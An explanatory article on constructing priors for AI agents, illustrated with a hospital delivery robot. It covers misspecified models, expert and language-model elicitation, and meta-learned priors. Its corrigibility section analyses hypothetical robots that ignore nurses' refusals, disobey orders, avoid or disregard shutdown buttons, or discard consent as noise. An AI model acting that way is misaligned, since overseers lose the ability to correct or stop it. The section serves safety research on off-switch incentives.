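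Adding more hypotheses does not always make the robot safer, either. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) ran simulations in which extra hypotheses made a Bayesian learner worse. In their simplest example, the learner predicted a number Y from an input X using polynomials of degree 0 (a constant) to 50. It assumed that the random noise in Y was equally large at every X.

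That assumption was false. For each data point, the experimenters tossed a simulated coin. On heads, they drew X at random between −1 and 1 and made Y pure noise around zero. On tails, they set both X and Y to exactly zero. The best prediction was Y = 0 everywhere, which the simplest model on the learner's list could express. Yet after 100 points the learner had fitted a curve to the noise and was predicting badly, even though the tails points lay exactly on the correct line and should have helped. When the experimenters trained it only on the noisy points, for which its assumption held, it did well.

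The main experiments used up to 50 or up to 100 input variables, of which only four mattered. When the noise was constant, the Bayesian learner did excellently, and equally well with 50 variables or 100. When half of the points were noiseless, it predicted poorly, included too many variables, and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data to do so with 100 variables than with 50. This suggests, but does not prove, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables.

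These findings qualify the result about settling on the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the theorems behind it need stronger conditions when none of the hypotheses is true than when one is. They attribute the problem to a Bayesian learner's use of an average of its hypotheses to make predictions. An average of several poor models can give the data more probability than the best single model does, so Bayes' rule keeps credence on the poor ones. The learner then has very low log loss but high squared error, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual values of Y, so this is not a problem for a designer who cares only about log loss.

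### Giving the data less weight

For designers who do care about squared error, Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising the likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. The SafeBayes method tries values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the average loss from predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It picks the value with the lowest total loss. Because each prediction comes from one hypothesis, poor models can't compensate for one another's faults as they do when their predictions are averaged.

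In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning when the assumption about noise was true and much better when it was false. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion did not work, which is unsurprising because that criterion relies on the incorrect model. Grünwald and van Ommen say they picked their false assumption to cause problems, and they leave open how often real data behave this way.

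Later researchers have found other ways to choose the learning rate. Jewson reviews several methods that aim to make a learner's stated uncertainty match its actual errors. For example, Syring and Martin, and later Matsubara and colleagues, choose η so that the learner's 95 per cent intervals contain the best-fitting value about 95 per cent of the time. Miller and Dunson instead have the learner update on the fact that the data were close to certain values, rather than on the exact values. Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. Some statisticians therefore change the loss function so that a few very surprising observations don't dominate the result.

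A lower learning rate would help the robot if outages came in runs. Suppose the lift stays either working or broken for ten trips at a time. Then 200 trips contain about as much information as 20 independent ones, and a robot that treats all 200 as independent will report a range of plausible outage rates about three times too narrow. Setting the learning rate η to 0.1 corrects this. The designer discounted the records from other hospitals by the same factor, but for a different reason.

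However, a lower learning rate does not make up for a missing hypothesis. If the robot with three rates sets η to 0.1, then after 6 outages in 20 trips it assigns a probability of 47 per cent to the 10 per cent rate, instead of 97 per cent. It is less confident in a wrong rate, but its expected outage rate also falls from 9.8 per cent to 6.7 per cent, further from the true 30 per cent.

The designer therefore has to work out which assumptions her hypotheses share. In the lift example, the flat catch-all works because it drops the false assumption that the rate is one of three values. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, all the added models shared the false assumption about noise, so they gave the learner more wrong models to choose from. A catch-all that let the outage rate vary by day and hour would help the robot more than a hundred extra hypotheses with constant rates.

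### Missing hypotheses about what people want

An agent may also have a prior over people's preferences, and leaving a possibility out of that prior can affect whether the agent accepts correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is trying to serve a person but doesn't know U, the value of its plan to her. The robot can carry out the plan at once, without giving her a chance to switch it off. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

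If she knows U and decides correctly, then asking is better than the best of the robot's other options by

min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first quantity in the braces is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. Both probabilities come from the robot's prior. If the prior leaves out either the good outcomes or the bad ones, the minimum is zero and the robot gains nothing by asking.

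Suppose the delivery robot finds a trolley in a corridor and plans to push it aside. Nine times in ten, pushing it helps and is worth +1. One time in ten, staff have left emergency equipment there on purpose, and moving it is worth −10. Pushing the trolley without asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1 on average. Asking a well-informed nurse first is worth 0.9 on average, because she allows the helpful moves and prevents the harmful ones.

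Suppose that nobody told the robot about emergency equipment, so its prior contains only the +1 case. Acting and asking then both appear to be worth 1, and any small difference can decide between them. If the robot thinks that nurses wrongly refuse one good plan in twenty, asking appears to be worth only 0.95. The robot will then push every trolley aside without asking, even though the true average value of doing so is still −0.1.

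A catch-all helps here too. If the robot gives the −10 case a credence of 1 per cent, a tenth of its real frequency, and nurses also wrongly approve one bad plan in twenty, the robot calculates that asking is worth 0.94 and acting 0.89, so it asks. An inaccurate prior can therefore still produce the right behaviour, but it must include a sufficiently bad case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The car's confidence is reasonable because the task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. But a robot that is missing a hypothesis has the same kind of confidence, and nothing in its calculations distinguishes the two situations. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines an extreme case, an agent that maximizes one fixed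 reward function and never doubts it. In that model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's competence.

Refusals won't teach the robot about the trolley either. If it has no hypothesis on which moving a trolley is harmful, it can only explain a nurse's refusal as a mistake. If it is also learning how reliable nurses are, repeated refusals will lower its estimate of their reliability. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent could get into this state by modifying itself. The agent might discard a concept such as consent because it seems unnecessary for earning reward, and would then treat human corrections that involve consent as noise. The paper offers this as a theoretical possibility and does not claim to have observed it in a deployed system.

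### Leaving out part of a preference

A designer may also omit a feature that people's preferences depend on. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person whose orders usually match her preferences. The robot treats each order as evidence about how much she cares about various features of an action, then does what its estimate favours, even if that means disobeying. If its prior and its assumptions about her errors are correct, a robot that acts on its posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can overrule her mistakes.

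In their simulations, a robot missing some of the features disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than a fully obedient one. To see why a missing feature leads to disobedience, suppose the delivery robot's prior covers only speed and battery use, and assumes that people want faster trips and lower power use. A night nurse orders it to take the ramp, which is slower and uses more power, because the lift wakes patients. No weights on speed and battery use could make the ramp the better choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and takes the lift. The robot could easily have explained her order if its features had included noise.

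Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. This is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's results, because the simulated robot's larger model contained the true preferences, whereas all the extra regression models were false. The advice therefore depends on the extra features including the ones that matter.

A preference may be hard to confirm even if the prior includes it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a case in which a person's action is optimal under two goals. After seeing the action, the robot's credence in her true goal is still below 1, however reliably she acts on her goals. For example, a nurse who sends the robot by lift might want speed or might not mind which way it goes.

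### Whether uncertainty can replace an off switch

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to serve a person whose preferences it has to infer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects to relying on the robot's uncertainty at all, because people need an off switch most when something else in the robot has failed, and that might be the prior.

In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so that it values the risky action at +54 where the user values it at −50. A faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of orders. In 5 per cent of cases, a faulty robot serves a user whom the risky action harms, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. Even if every other case earned the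 maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown button that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that continuing is better.

If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the button, people can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. The average is then 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly compensates it works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off. If avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, the faulty robot avoids it.

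The error Carey describes is in the reward function, but he says that an incorrect prior could easily produce the same failures. The trolley example supports this, because the robot there disregards the nurse without any programming error. Carey also finds a gap in a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues. Under their safeguard, the robot obeys for an initial period and keeps obeying if its model explains the orders badly. But if the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it tries to do either, it will predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the check. It will then do the wrong thing indefinitely, and will never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

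Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the prior is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to disable it, and he leaves open how to arrange that. Uncertainty about preferences can still be useful. The trolley robot with a 1 per cent catch-all asks more often, and it needs no special module to do so. But Carey's argument does show that the designer can't treat this uncertainty as protection against her own omissions, because it covers only the possibilities she included.

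Later work has not refuted that objection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts that Carey's result shows a robot may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's preferences from her choices between pairs of options, and they confirm that it must be uncertain about those preferences to leave its off switch alone. But they assume that the robot and the person both know the correct prior, the assumption Carey questions.

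Their running example also shows how a flexible prior can still leave out some hypotheses. The robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto, and its prior allows her enjoyment to vary with the amount of butter in almost any pattern. To keep the example simple, they hold every other ingredient fixed. In a real kitchen, the same prior could not represent the possibility that her enjoyment also depends on the salt.

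## Turning records and expert judgement into probabilities

Once the designer has a list of hypotheses, she must assign each one a probability. For the lift, this means choosing a and b in a Beta distribution. She first states exactly which quantity the prior describes and lists the evidence about it. She then decides which past cases are comparable, corrects for biases in how people kept the records, fits a distribution, and shows an expert what the distribution implies. The fitting takes a minute, and most of the serious mistakes happen in the steps before it.

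### Stating the quantity

A maintenance log shows how much of the time a lift is out of order, but a robot needs to know on what share of its own trips the lift will be out. Suppose a lift is out for four hours a week, always during the working day. It is out 2.4 per cent of the time, but a robot that works twelve hours a day from Monday to Friday, and spreads its trips evenly, will find it out on 6.7 per cent of trips.

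The designer must also distinguish uncertainty about a rate or average from variation between cases. Salaries, for example, vary widely even when their average is known precisely. In *OpenEstimate*, a test of priors from language models, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tell the models to express uncertainty about a population's average and to ignore how much individuals differ.

Her list of evidence should record where each item came from and which experts have already seen it.

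### Choosing a reference class

The other hospitals' records show 10 outages in 200 trips (5 per cent). Suppose 50 of those trips were in old buildings, with 6 outages (12 per cent), and 50 were on lifts of the same make as the robot's, with 1 outage (2 per cent). The robot's hospital is also old, so its lift belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call such a group a reference class. The reference class problem is that all three frequencies are correct, but the designer needs one prior.

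The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, according to the website Bayesian Statistics. His rule excludes "all hospitals" but gives no way to choose between old buildings and lifts of the same make, since neither class contains the other. The overlap of these two classes is narrower, but if it has only 10 trips and no outages, its statistics are hardly reliable. The narrowest possible class is a single trip, whose outage frequency is either 0 or 1.

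Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the view that probabilities are frequencies and also versions of its main rivals, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Some versions seem to avoid the problem, but he calls them "no-theory" theories of probability. For example, if any coherent credence is acceptable, the designer never has to choose a reference class, but she also has no reason to prefer 5 per cent to 50.

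*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. A manufacturer with robots in 500 hospitals could check whether its predictions were right on average in old buildings and for each make of lift, but this wouldn't help a designer with only one lift.

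She can still ask why the classes differ. If old buildings have more outages because their motors are old, and this hospital replaced its motor last year, the building's age is irrelevant. She can also work out whether the choice of class affects what the robot does. Suppose she gives each class the weight of 20 imagined trips, and the ramp is again better when the chance of an outage is above 20 per cent.

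| Reference class | Prior | Expected rate at the start | After 6 outages in 20 trips | After 12 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old buildings | Beta(2.4,17.6) | 12% | 21% | 24% |
| All hospitals | Beta(1,19) | 5% | 17.5% | 22% |
| Same make | Beta(0.4,19.6) | 2% | 16% | 21% |

All three robots take the lift on the first morning and prefer the ramp after 40 trips. With these data, the choice of class affects about 20 trips, or half a day's work, which matters little if the robot is carrying linen.

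If it is carrying urgent medicine, the designer can mix the priors instead of choosing one. Suppose she gives the old-buildings prior and the same-make prior a credence of one half each. Six outages in 20 trips are about 27 times as probable under the first, so its credence rises to 96 per cent. If the lift had worked on all 20 trips, it would have fallen to 18 per cent. (With separate records from many hospitals, she could estimate how much each feature matters.)

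### Correcting the records

Suppose porters logged every trip on which the lift was out, because they had to explain the delay, but only half of the trips on which it worked. The 190 working trips in the log then represent 380, and the true outage rate is 10/390, or 2.6 per cent. The bias could also go the other way, because porters who see an out-of-order sign and take the stairs may not log a lift trip.

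More records of the same kind won't reveal this error, because they have the same gap. The designer needs a count from another source. If the pharmacy sent out 390 deliveries by lift and the log contains 200, then 190 are missing, and she has to find out which ones.

Records can also be accurate but out of date. Suppose 9 of the 10 outages occurred in the first 100 trips and 1 in the last 100. If the rate had been steady, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The designer would see the drop if she plotted outages by date, and could then ask what had changed. If the hospitals had hired a new maintenance firm, and the robot's hospital uses the same firm, the last 100 trips are the better guide. The records will not show a change made after the last entry, such as a new lift motor, so she can learn about it only by asking someone at the hospital.

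Another error is to count the same evidence twice, once in the prior and once as data. Suppose the designer counts all 200 trips in full and installs Beta(10,190), and the robot then updates on the same log. It ends up with Beta(20,380). The mean is still 5 per cent, but the distribution is narrower by a factor of about 1.4, as if there had been 400 trips. A near-perfect match between the prior and the first batch of data is a warning sign of this error. Otherwise it shows only later, when actual rates fall outside the robot's stated range too often.

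Double counting is harder to notice when some of the evidence is an expert's estimate. If the lift engineer bases her estimate of 5 per cent on the same 200 records, adding her estimate to those records counts them twice. The list of evidence should therefore include what each expert has seen.

### Asking experts

Kueck and de Freitas (2010), in *Where do priors and causal models come from?*, point out that people don't hold beliefs as probability distributions, and that the shortcuts they use when asked for probabilities lead to biases. They recommend treating a question to an expert as one of several ways to get information, each with a cost. In their example, a program had to work out which of five variables caused which others, from 29,281 possibilities. A set of 20 observations cost 1 unit, an expert's answer about one causal link cost 2, and an experiment cost 3. At each step the program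 chose the option with the most expected information relative to its cost. It started with observations and questioned the expert only towards the end, when few links were still in doubt.

This suggests that the designer should study the log first, then ask the engineer about what it doesn't show, such as why old buildings have more outages. But if she also wants the engineer's independent estimate of the rate, she shouldn't reveal the log's totals beforehand.

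The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings several experts together with a facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps. The experts learn some probability and practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests and the evidence they are relying on. Each expert gives a minimum and maximum for the quantity, then a median, then quartiles, an order meant to reduce overconfidence and the pull of a first guess. (In an alternative that Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, call the roulette method, experts place chips in bins to build a histogram.)

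The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers, and the group discusses the differences. The experts then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They can do this without giving up their own opinions. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) stresses that experts need to see, during the session, what their answers imply.

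Cooke's method, also known as the classical method, replaces the discussion with a formula. The experts first answer seed questions, to which the facilitator already knows the answers. An expert's calibration score C is high if the true answers fall inside her intervals about as often as she said they would. Her information score I is high if those intervals are narrow. Her weight w is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The group's prior is the weighted average of the individual priors:

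f(p) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(p)

For example, suppose the lift engineer scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, while the building manager scores 0.05 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5 and 0.1, so the engineer gets 83 per cent of the weight, even though the manager's intervals are narrower. Some other methods multiply the experts' priors together, with the serious drawback that one expert can permanently rule out a rate for the whole group by giving it zero probability.

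Williams and colleagues compared these methods during the planning of a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. They scored the resulting priors on questions with known answers. SHELF did best, but Cooke's method and a simple equal-weight average also beat the individual experts. The comparison covered only one elicitation for one trial, so the ranking could easily change with different experts. The earlier studies that Williams and colleagues review differ on whether Cooke's weights improve on equal ones. Clemen found that Cooke's weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated priors, while Lin and Cheng found that the two performed similarly. Both found that relying on the single best expert was worse.

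Calibration is also difficult to measure in practice. Bolger and Rowe, whom Williams and colleagues cite, estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than most lift engineers would agree to make. The evidence for consulting a second expert is therefore better than the evidence for any particular way of weighting the two.

### Showing an expert what her answer implies

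Suppose the engineer gives a median outage rate of 5 per cent. One number can determine only one parameter, so the designer keeps a at 1 and solves for b. Under Beta(1,b), the probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ᵇ. This probability must be 0.5 at the median, so 0.95ᵇ = 0.5, which gives b = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5.

The robot's earlier prior, Beta(1,19), has a mean of 5 per cent but a median of 3.6 per cent. If the designer had asked the engineer for a "best estimate", the engineer could have given either figure.

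Beta(1,13.5) also implies two probabilities that the engineer never stated. The probability that the rate exceeds 20 per cent is 0.8 to the power 13.5, or about 1 in 20 (0.049). The probability that it is below 1 per cent is about 1 in 8. The designer should ask the engineer whether she accepts both.

The engineer might say that 1 in 20 is far too high, because any hospital would call her firm long before its lift failed on a fifth of trips. The designer then has to change a as well. Beta(2,32) has almost the same median but gives only about a 1 in 170 chance of a rate above 20 per cent. If the engineer thinks this is too low, the designer can choose a value of a between 1 and 2 to get a chance in between.

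Her answer can change the robot's route. After 6 outages in 20 trips, the expected outage rate is 20.3 per cent under the first prior and 14.8 per cent under the second. The ramp is the better route when the rate is above 20 per cent, so a robot with the first prior takes the ramp, while one with the second keeps using the lift.

The question can also reveal an inconsistency. If the engineer accepts 1 in 20 but then mentions that two of the ten hospital lifts she services are that bad, her answers conflict unless this lift is unusually good. She may have been thinking of a well-maintained lift when she gave the median.

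### Asking a language model

A designer without an engineer to consult might ask a large language model, which can turn a verbal description into the parameters of a probability distribution. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model returned the flat Beta(1,1) when told that there was no information about a coin. This example doesn't test whether a model has useful information about lifts.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models for priors on the weights in linear prediction models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. They worded each request in 100 ways, got a mean and standard deviation for each weight from each wording, and combined the answers into a mixture distribution. Of the six tasks, four used public medical data on heart disease, diabetes, hypothyroidism and breast cancer. Another used an artificial equation that the prompt gave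 in full, and the last used private data from home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in 78 people with dementia.

They compared these priors with an uninformative one that gave every weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the infection task, the priors from all three models gave better accuracy at every amount of training data. About 15 labelled examples were enough to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 220 more days of data collection. The 220-day figure is partly hypothetical, because the researchers added a sleep sensor during the study but made the comparison as if it had been there from the start.

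The results elsewhere were mixed. On diabetes, the prior from a small DeepSeek model did worse than the uninformative one. When GPT-3.5-turbo was told only that the artificial relationship was linear, it returned confident guesses about the weights, which also did worse than the uninformative prior. These models are now old, but later studies have found similar problems.

A prior with a standard deviation of 1 on every weight is also easy to beat. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) compared the language model's prior with stronger alternatives, including priors centred on zero whose width depends on the data. They tested 18 external problems with 20 training examples each. The language model's prior clearly reduced error on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, made little difference on eight, and increased error on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent. Two of those four used synthetic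 data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated.

Renda and colleagues measured how many observations such priors are worth. They asked six models about 178 averages and proportions concerning jobs, company finance and health, and found that the priors were worth about five observations each. If that held for lifts, a model's estimate of 5 per cent would justify a prior of about Beta(0.25, 4.75), with a quarter of the weight that the designer gave to the other hospitals' records.

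Language models usually give intervals that are too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95 per cent intervals on questions about personality, health and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning gave no consistent improvement. On questions from an American health survey, the median guess was 18 per cent, while the median true value was 40.3 per cent. If a model similarly underestimated how often a lift fails, an unreliable lift would look safe.

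A designer also can't rely on a language model to identify which of its priors is better. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that the models' more confident priors were often worse than their vaguer ones, and that the models misjudged which set was better.

Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with a method that resembles Cooke's seed questions. They used 30 per cent of the questions to measure how far the truth lay from each estimate, relative to the width of the stated interval. They then widened the intervals for the remaining questions, which brought most groups close to 95 per cent coverage. To do the same, the designer would need similar questions with known answers, such as outage rates for other lifts.

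A model may also do well in these studies because it has seen the test data. Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the opening rows of the four public data sets and asked it to continue. The model reproduced the next part of the heart disease and breast cancer data exactly, but it could not complete random rows from any of the sets. They argue that memorized rows matter little when the model supplies only a prior, and the private infection data support this claim.

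But a model can have learned the answer from its training data without memorising the rows of the data set. Zou and Liu note that the signs of the weights for standard data sets appear in hundreds of tutorials. They therefore tested a model on 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent to be in its training data. With 20 examples, its prior reduced error by 5.8 per cent. The model could not have memorised these sales, but it may have memorised long-standing patterns in house prices. Memorised patterns would be useful to a designer if they held for her hospital. However, a model's success on well-known data sets could lead her to overestimate how much it has learned about an obscure lift.

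Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much either. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors in different answers, even when they reworded the question or used another company's model. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A designer who treated those 20 answers as independent evidence would again be double counting, and her prior would be about 4.5 times too narrow. *AutoElicit*'s mixture avoids this narrowing, but the repetition doesn't make its centre more accurate.

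Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report each input's overall association with the outcome, when Zou and Liu had asked for its effect with the other inputs held fixed. For the lift, a model might report that old buildings have many more outages, when most of that difference is due to old motors. A designer who used this figure alongside the motor's age would count the effect of the motor's age twice.

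The safest method in Zou and Liu's tests was a mixture of the language model's prior and a vaguer one, weighted by how well each fitted the data. On the external problems, its error was never more than 7.5 per cent above that of the best choice in hindsight. A rule that either accepted or rejected the model's prior was up to 13.9 per cent worse than the best choice, because it sometimes accepted a harmful prior.

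## Learning a prior from other environments and simulators

The designer counted 200 trips in other hospitals as only 20, based on her own judgement of how similar the lifts are. With separate records from each hospital, she could estimate that similarity from data instead. If she has no such records, or if the environment is too complicated for a Beta distribution, she can let the robot practise in many simulated buildings and learn its prior from them. With either method, the prior's accuracy depends on how well those other environments represent the hospital where the robot will work.

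### Estimating how much hospitals differ

At the lower level of a hierarchical model, each hospital has its own outage rate, the probability that the lift is out on a trip there. At the upper level, these rates come from a distribution, such as Beta(a, b), that describes the whole population of hospitals. The robot's hospital is one more draw from that population, so the upper distribution can serve as the robot's prior. In empirical Bayes, the designer estimates a and b from the records and then treats them as known.

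She needs two quantities, the average rate m and the standard deviation s of the true rates between hospitals. A Beta distribution with mean m and strength n = a + b has a variance of m(1 − m)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to s² gives

n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

If m is 5 per cent and s is 5 percentage points, the strength is 0.0475/0.0025 − 1, or 18, which is close to the designer's guess of 20. If s is 2 points, the strength is about 118. The formula doesn't include the number of recorded trips. A million trips elsewhere would give very precise estimates of m and s, but the robot's own lift could still be better or worse than average. A designer who uses Beta(10,190), which counts all 200 trips in full, is assuming that hospitals differ by only about 1.5 points.

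Chance makes observed rates vary more than true rates. Suppose ten hospitals each recorded 20 trips. Even if every lift had a true rate of 5 per cent, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. A designer who put that figure into the formula would get a strength of 19, although the lifts were all identical. She has to remove the sampling noise first. With t trips per hospital, the variance of the observed rates is on average m(1 − m)/t + s²(1 − 1/t), and she can solve this for s², the variance of the true rates.

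Suppose five of the ten hospitals had no outages, two had one, two had two, and one had four. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. After the correction, s is 4.7 points and the strength is about 21. But if one of the worst hospital's four outages had happened at a hospital with none, s would be 2.1 points and the strength about 111. Ten hospitals with 20 trips each are too few to estimate the strength reliably. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model therefore puts a prior on the strength as well, and averages over all the strengths that fit the records reasonably well. The designer's opinion then matters again, because she chooses the prior on the strength, but it matters less as she adds hospitals.

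The calculation also assumes that the robot's hospital is typical of the group. If hospitals tend to buy delivery robots because their lifts are unreliable, a mean estimated from the records of hospitals without robots will be too low.

### Acquiring a prior through practice

Meta-learning trains a network across many tasks so that it learns quickly in a new one. The lift example shows why the network comes to use the distribution of its training tasks as its prior.

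Suppose the designer simulates a million buildings, draws each outage rate from Beta(1,19), and trains a network to predict from earlier trips whether the lift will be out on the next one, without showing it the rate. In about 6,800 of the buildings, the lift is out on exactly 6 of the first 20 trips. These buildings have different outage rates, but the network has seen nothing that distinguishes their rates, so it does best by making the same prediction for all of them. The lift is out on the twenty-first trip in about 17.5 per cent of these buildings, so forecasting that probability minimises average log loss. This probability is also the mean of Beta(7,33), the posterior that the robot calculated with Bayes' rule.

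The same reasoning applies to every other history, so a network that minimises its training loss must predict as a Bayesian with the prior Beta(1,19) would. The numbers 1 and 19 appear nowhere in the network or the loss function, and affect training only through how often each kind of building turns up. If the network chooses actions instead of making forecasts, training favours the action with the best average return across the buildings that fit the history so far.

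The network needs enough memory to tell relevant histories apart, enough training to get close to the minimum, and enough examples of each history. Only about 23 of the million buildings have 12 outages in the first 20 trips, so mistakes about those buildings barely affect the training loss. A network could match the ideal Bayesian almost perfectly on average and still predict badly for an exceptionally unreliable lift.

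Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesians. On the ten prediction tasks, they gave a network and an exact Bayesian agent the same observations and added up the KL divergences between the network's forecasts and the agent's. On the four slot-machine tasks, they compared winnings instead, because several policies can be equally good.

The researchers also compared how the agents worked internally. An exact Bayesian agent playing slot machines that either pay out or don't needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine. The researchers trained one network to translate summaries like this into the trained agent's memory states, and another to translate in the opposite direction. When either agent was given states translated from the other, it made approximately the same predictions or choices as the other. The similarity of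 the memory states alone is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well.

One drawback of training a network to imitate a Bayesian is that the network acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls this ambiguity-neutrality and describes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. The paper tests these changes in simple decision experiments, which are much easier than running a delivery service.

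### Writing a generator of practice problems

A prior-fitted network applies meta-learning to whole data sets. The designer writes a program that generates synthetic problems and trains a network to solve them. The program defines a prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data that a prior leads one to expect before seeing any. For complicated data, writing such a program can be much easier than writing a formula for the prior.

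The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Suppose the robot's manufacturer has a table with one row per hospital, showing the make of lift, the age of its motor and whether the lift is often out of order. Without any further training, TabPFN takes the whole table and the details of a new hospital as input and returns a probability that the new lift is often out of order.

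*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates synthetic tables for training a predictive neural network. For each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random noise into the causes at the top and passes the results along the arrows. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise. The program then picks some points in the diagram as the table's columns and another as the quantity to predict. The researchers trained the predictive network on about 100 million of these tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

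The researchers tested TabPFN on 29 real classification data sets with up to 10,000 rows each. On a scale from 0 for the worst method on each data set to 1 for the best, TabPFN scored 0.952. CatBoost, a decision-tree method, was the next best at 0.822. These scores show that TabPFN was usually near the top, but not how many more predictions it got right. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed a combination of other methods that the researchers had tuned for four hours.

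The choice of generator can greatly affect performance. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network on 40,000 tables from each of twelve generators. They measured the probability that the network would rank a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 21 real data sets, the score was 0.576 with the first TabPFN generator and 0.834 with the best new one.

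That best generator mixed several kinds of mathematical relationship within each table. Adding realistic flaws such as missing values, outliers and wrong labels to a simpler generator was almost as effective, raising its score from 0.788 to 0.832. Combining the two improvements gave 0.830, no better than either alone. Bouadi and colleagues suspect that the network had too little training to learn from such varied tables. TabPFN itself trained on about 2,500 times as many tables, so the figure of 0.576 is weak evidence about the released model. The ranking of generators could also change with longer training.

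Other developers have changed what their generators assume. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a version of TabPFN whose generator lets causal relationships change over time, which would suit a lift that is wearing out. Some developers also train on real tables. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI, these tables can supply patterns that a synthetic prior misses, but they limit the variety of the training data, and developers must keep them separate from the tables used for testing.

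Neuralk-AI's own open models are trained only on synthetic tables. The larger one ranked fourth of 109 entries on the public TabArena leaderboard in November 2026, so a prior learned entirely from synthetic tables can work very well on real ones.

### Where synthetic problems fall short

These results are averages, and *Seldon TFM family* states the general limitation that a prior-fitted network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those it was trained on. The developers discard any generated table whose columns don't help to predict the target, so the resulting prior leaves out the possibility that every column is useless. The manufacturer would need that hypothesis if it had recorded only the colour of each lift's doors.

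Differences between groups have caused more visible problems. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 data sets. Prior-fitted networks and similar models did best when the test rows were a random sample from the same pool as the training rows. Conventional methods did better when the test rows came from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data, and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, so bias against prior-fitted networks and similar models is unlikely to explain the results.

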